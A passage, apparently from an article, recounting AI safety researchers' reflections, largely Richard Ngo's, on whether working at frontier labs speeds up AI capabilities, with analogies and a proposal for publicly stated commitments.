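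Marks asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. If so, he is probably not doing the work just to help Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work is commercially valuable. He compares people in his position to engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight better. Ngo likes the comparison and extends it. He imagines peace campaigners before the First World War taking such jobs, and their success attracting large investments in weapons. Each improvement might save lives, but the campaigners could no longer tell which of their colleagues were still trying to prevent the war.

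Irving thought the benefits of safety work inside companies often outweighed the harm of speeding up AI, but he wrote, in a passage Ngo quotes, that he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He left for the British institute. By June 2026, when Tom Reed interviewed him, he had co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on neglected approaches.

Ngo's most practical proposal is for people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If Amodei had publicly explained that he intended not to push capabilities forward, for instance, Anthropic's staff could have confronted him when the company began pushing them forward. Others can check such a statement without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

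Researchers who hold back risky work rarely get credit for it. Jan Kulveit told Ngo that in early 2023 his research group in Prague saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, including having them write out their reasoning. The group published none of them and continued its theoretical work. For the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit pointed out that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for how he left OpenAI, but would hardly have noticed him if he had never joined. Ngo agreed that the same applied to him, and that readers should be more sceptical of his advice because his prestige and savings came partly from working at OpenAI.
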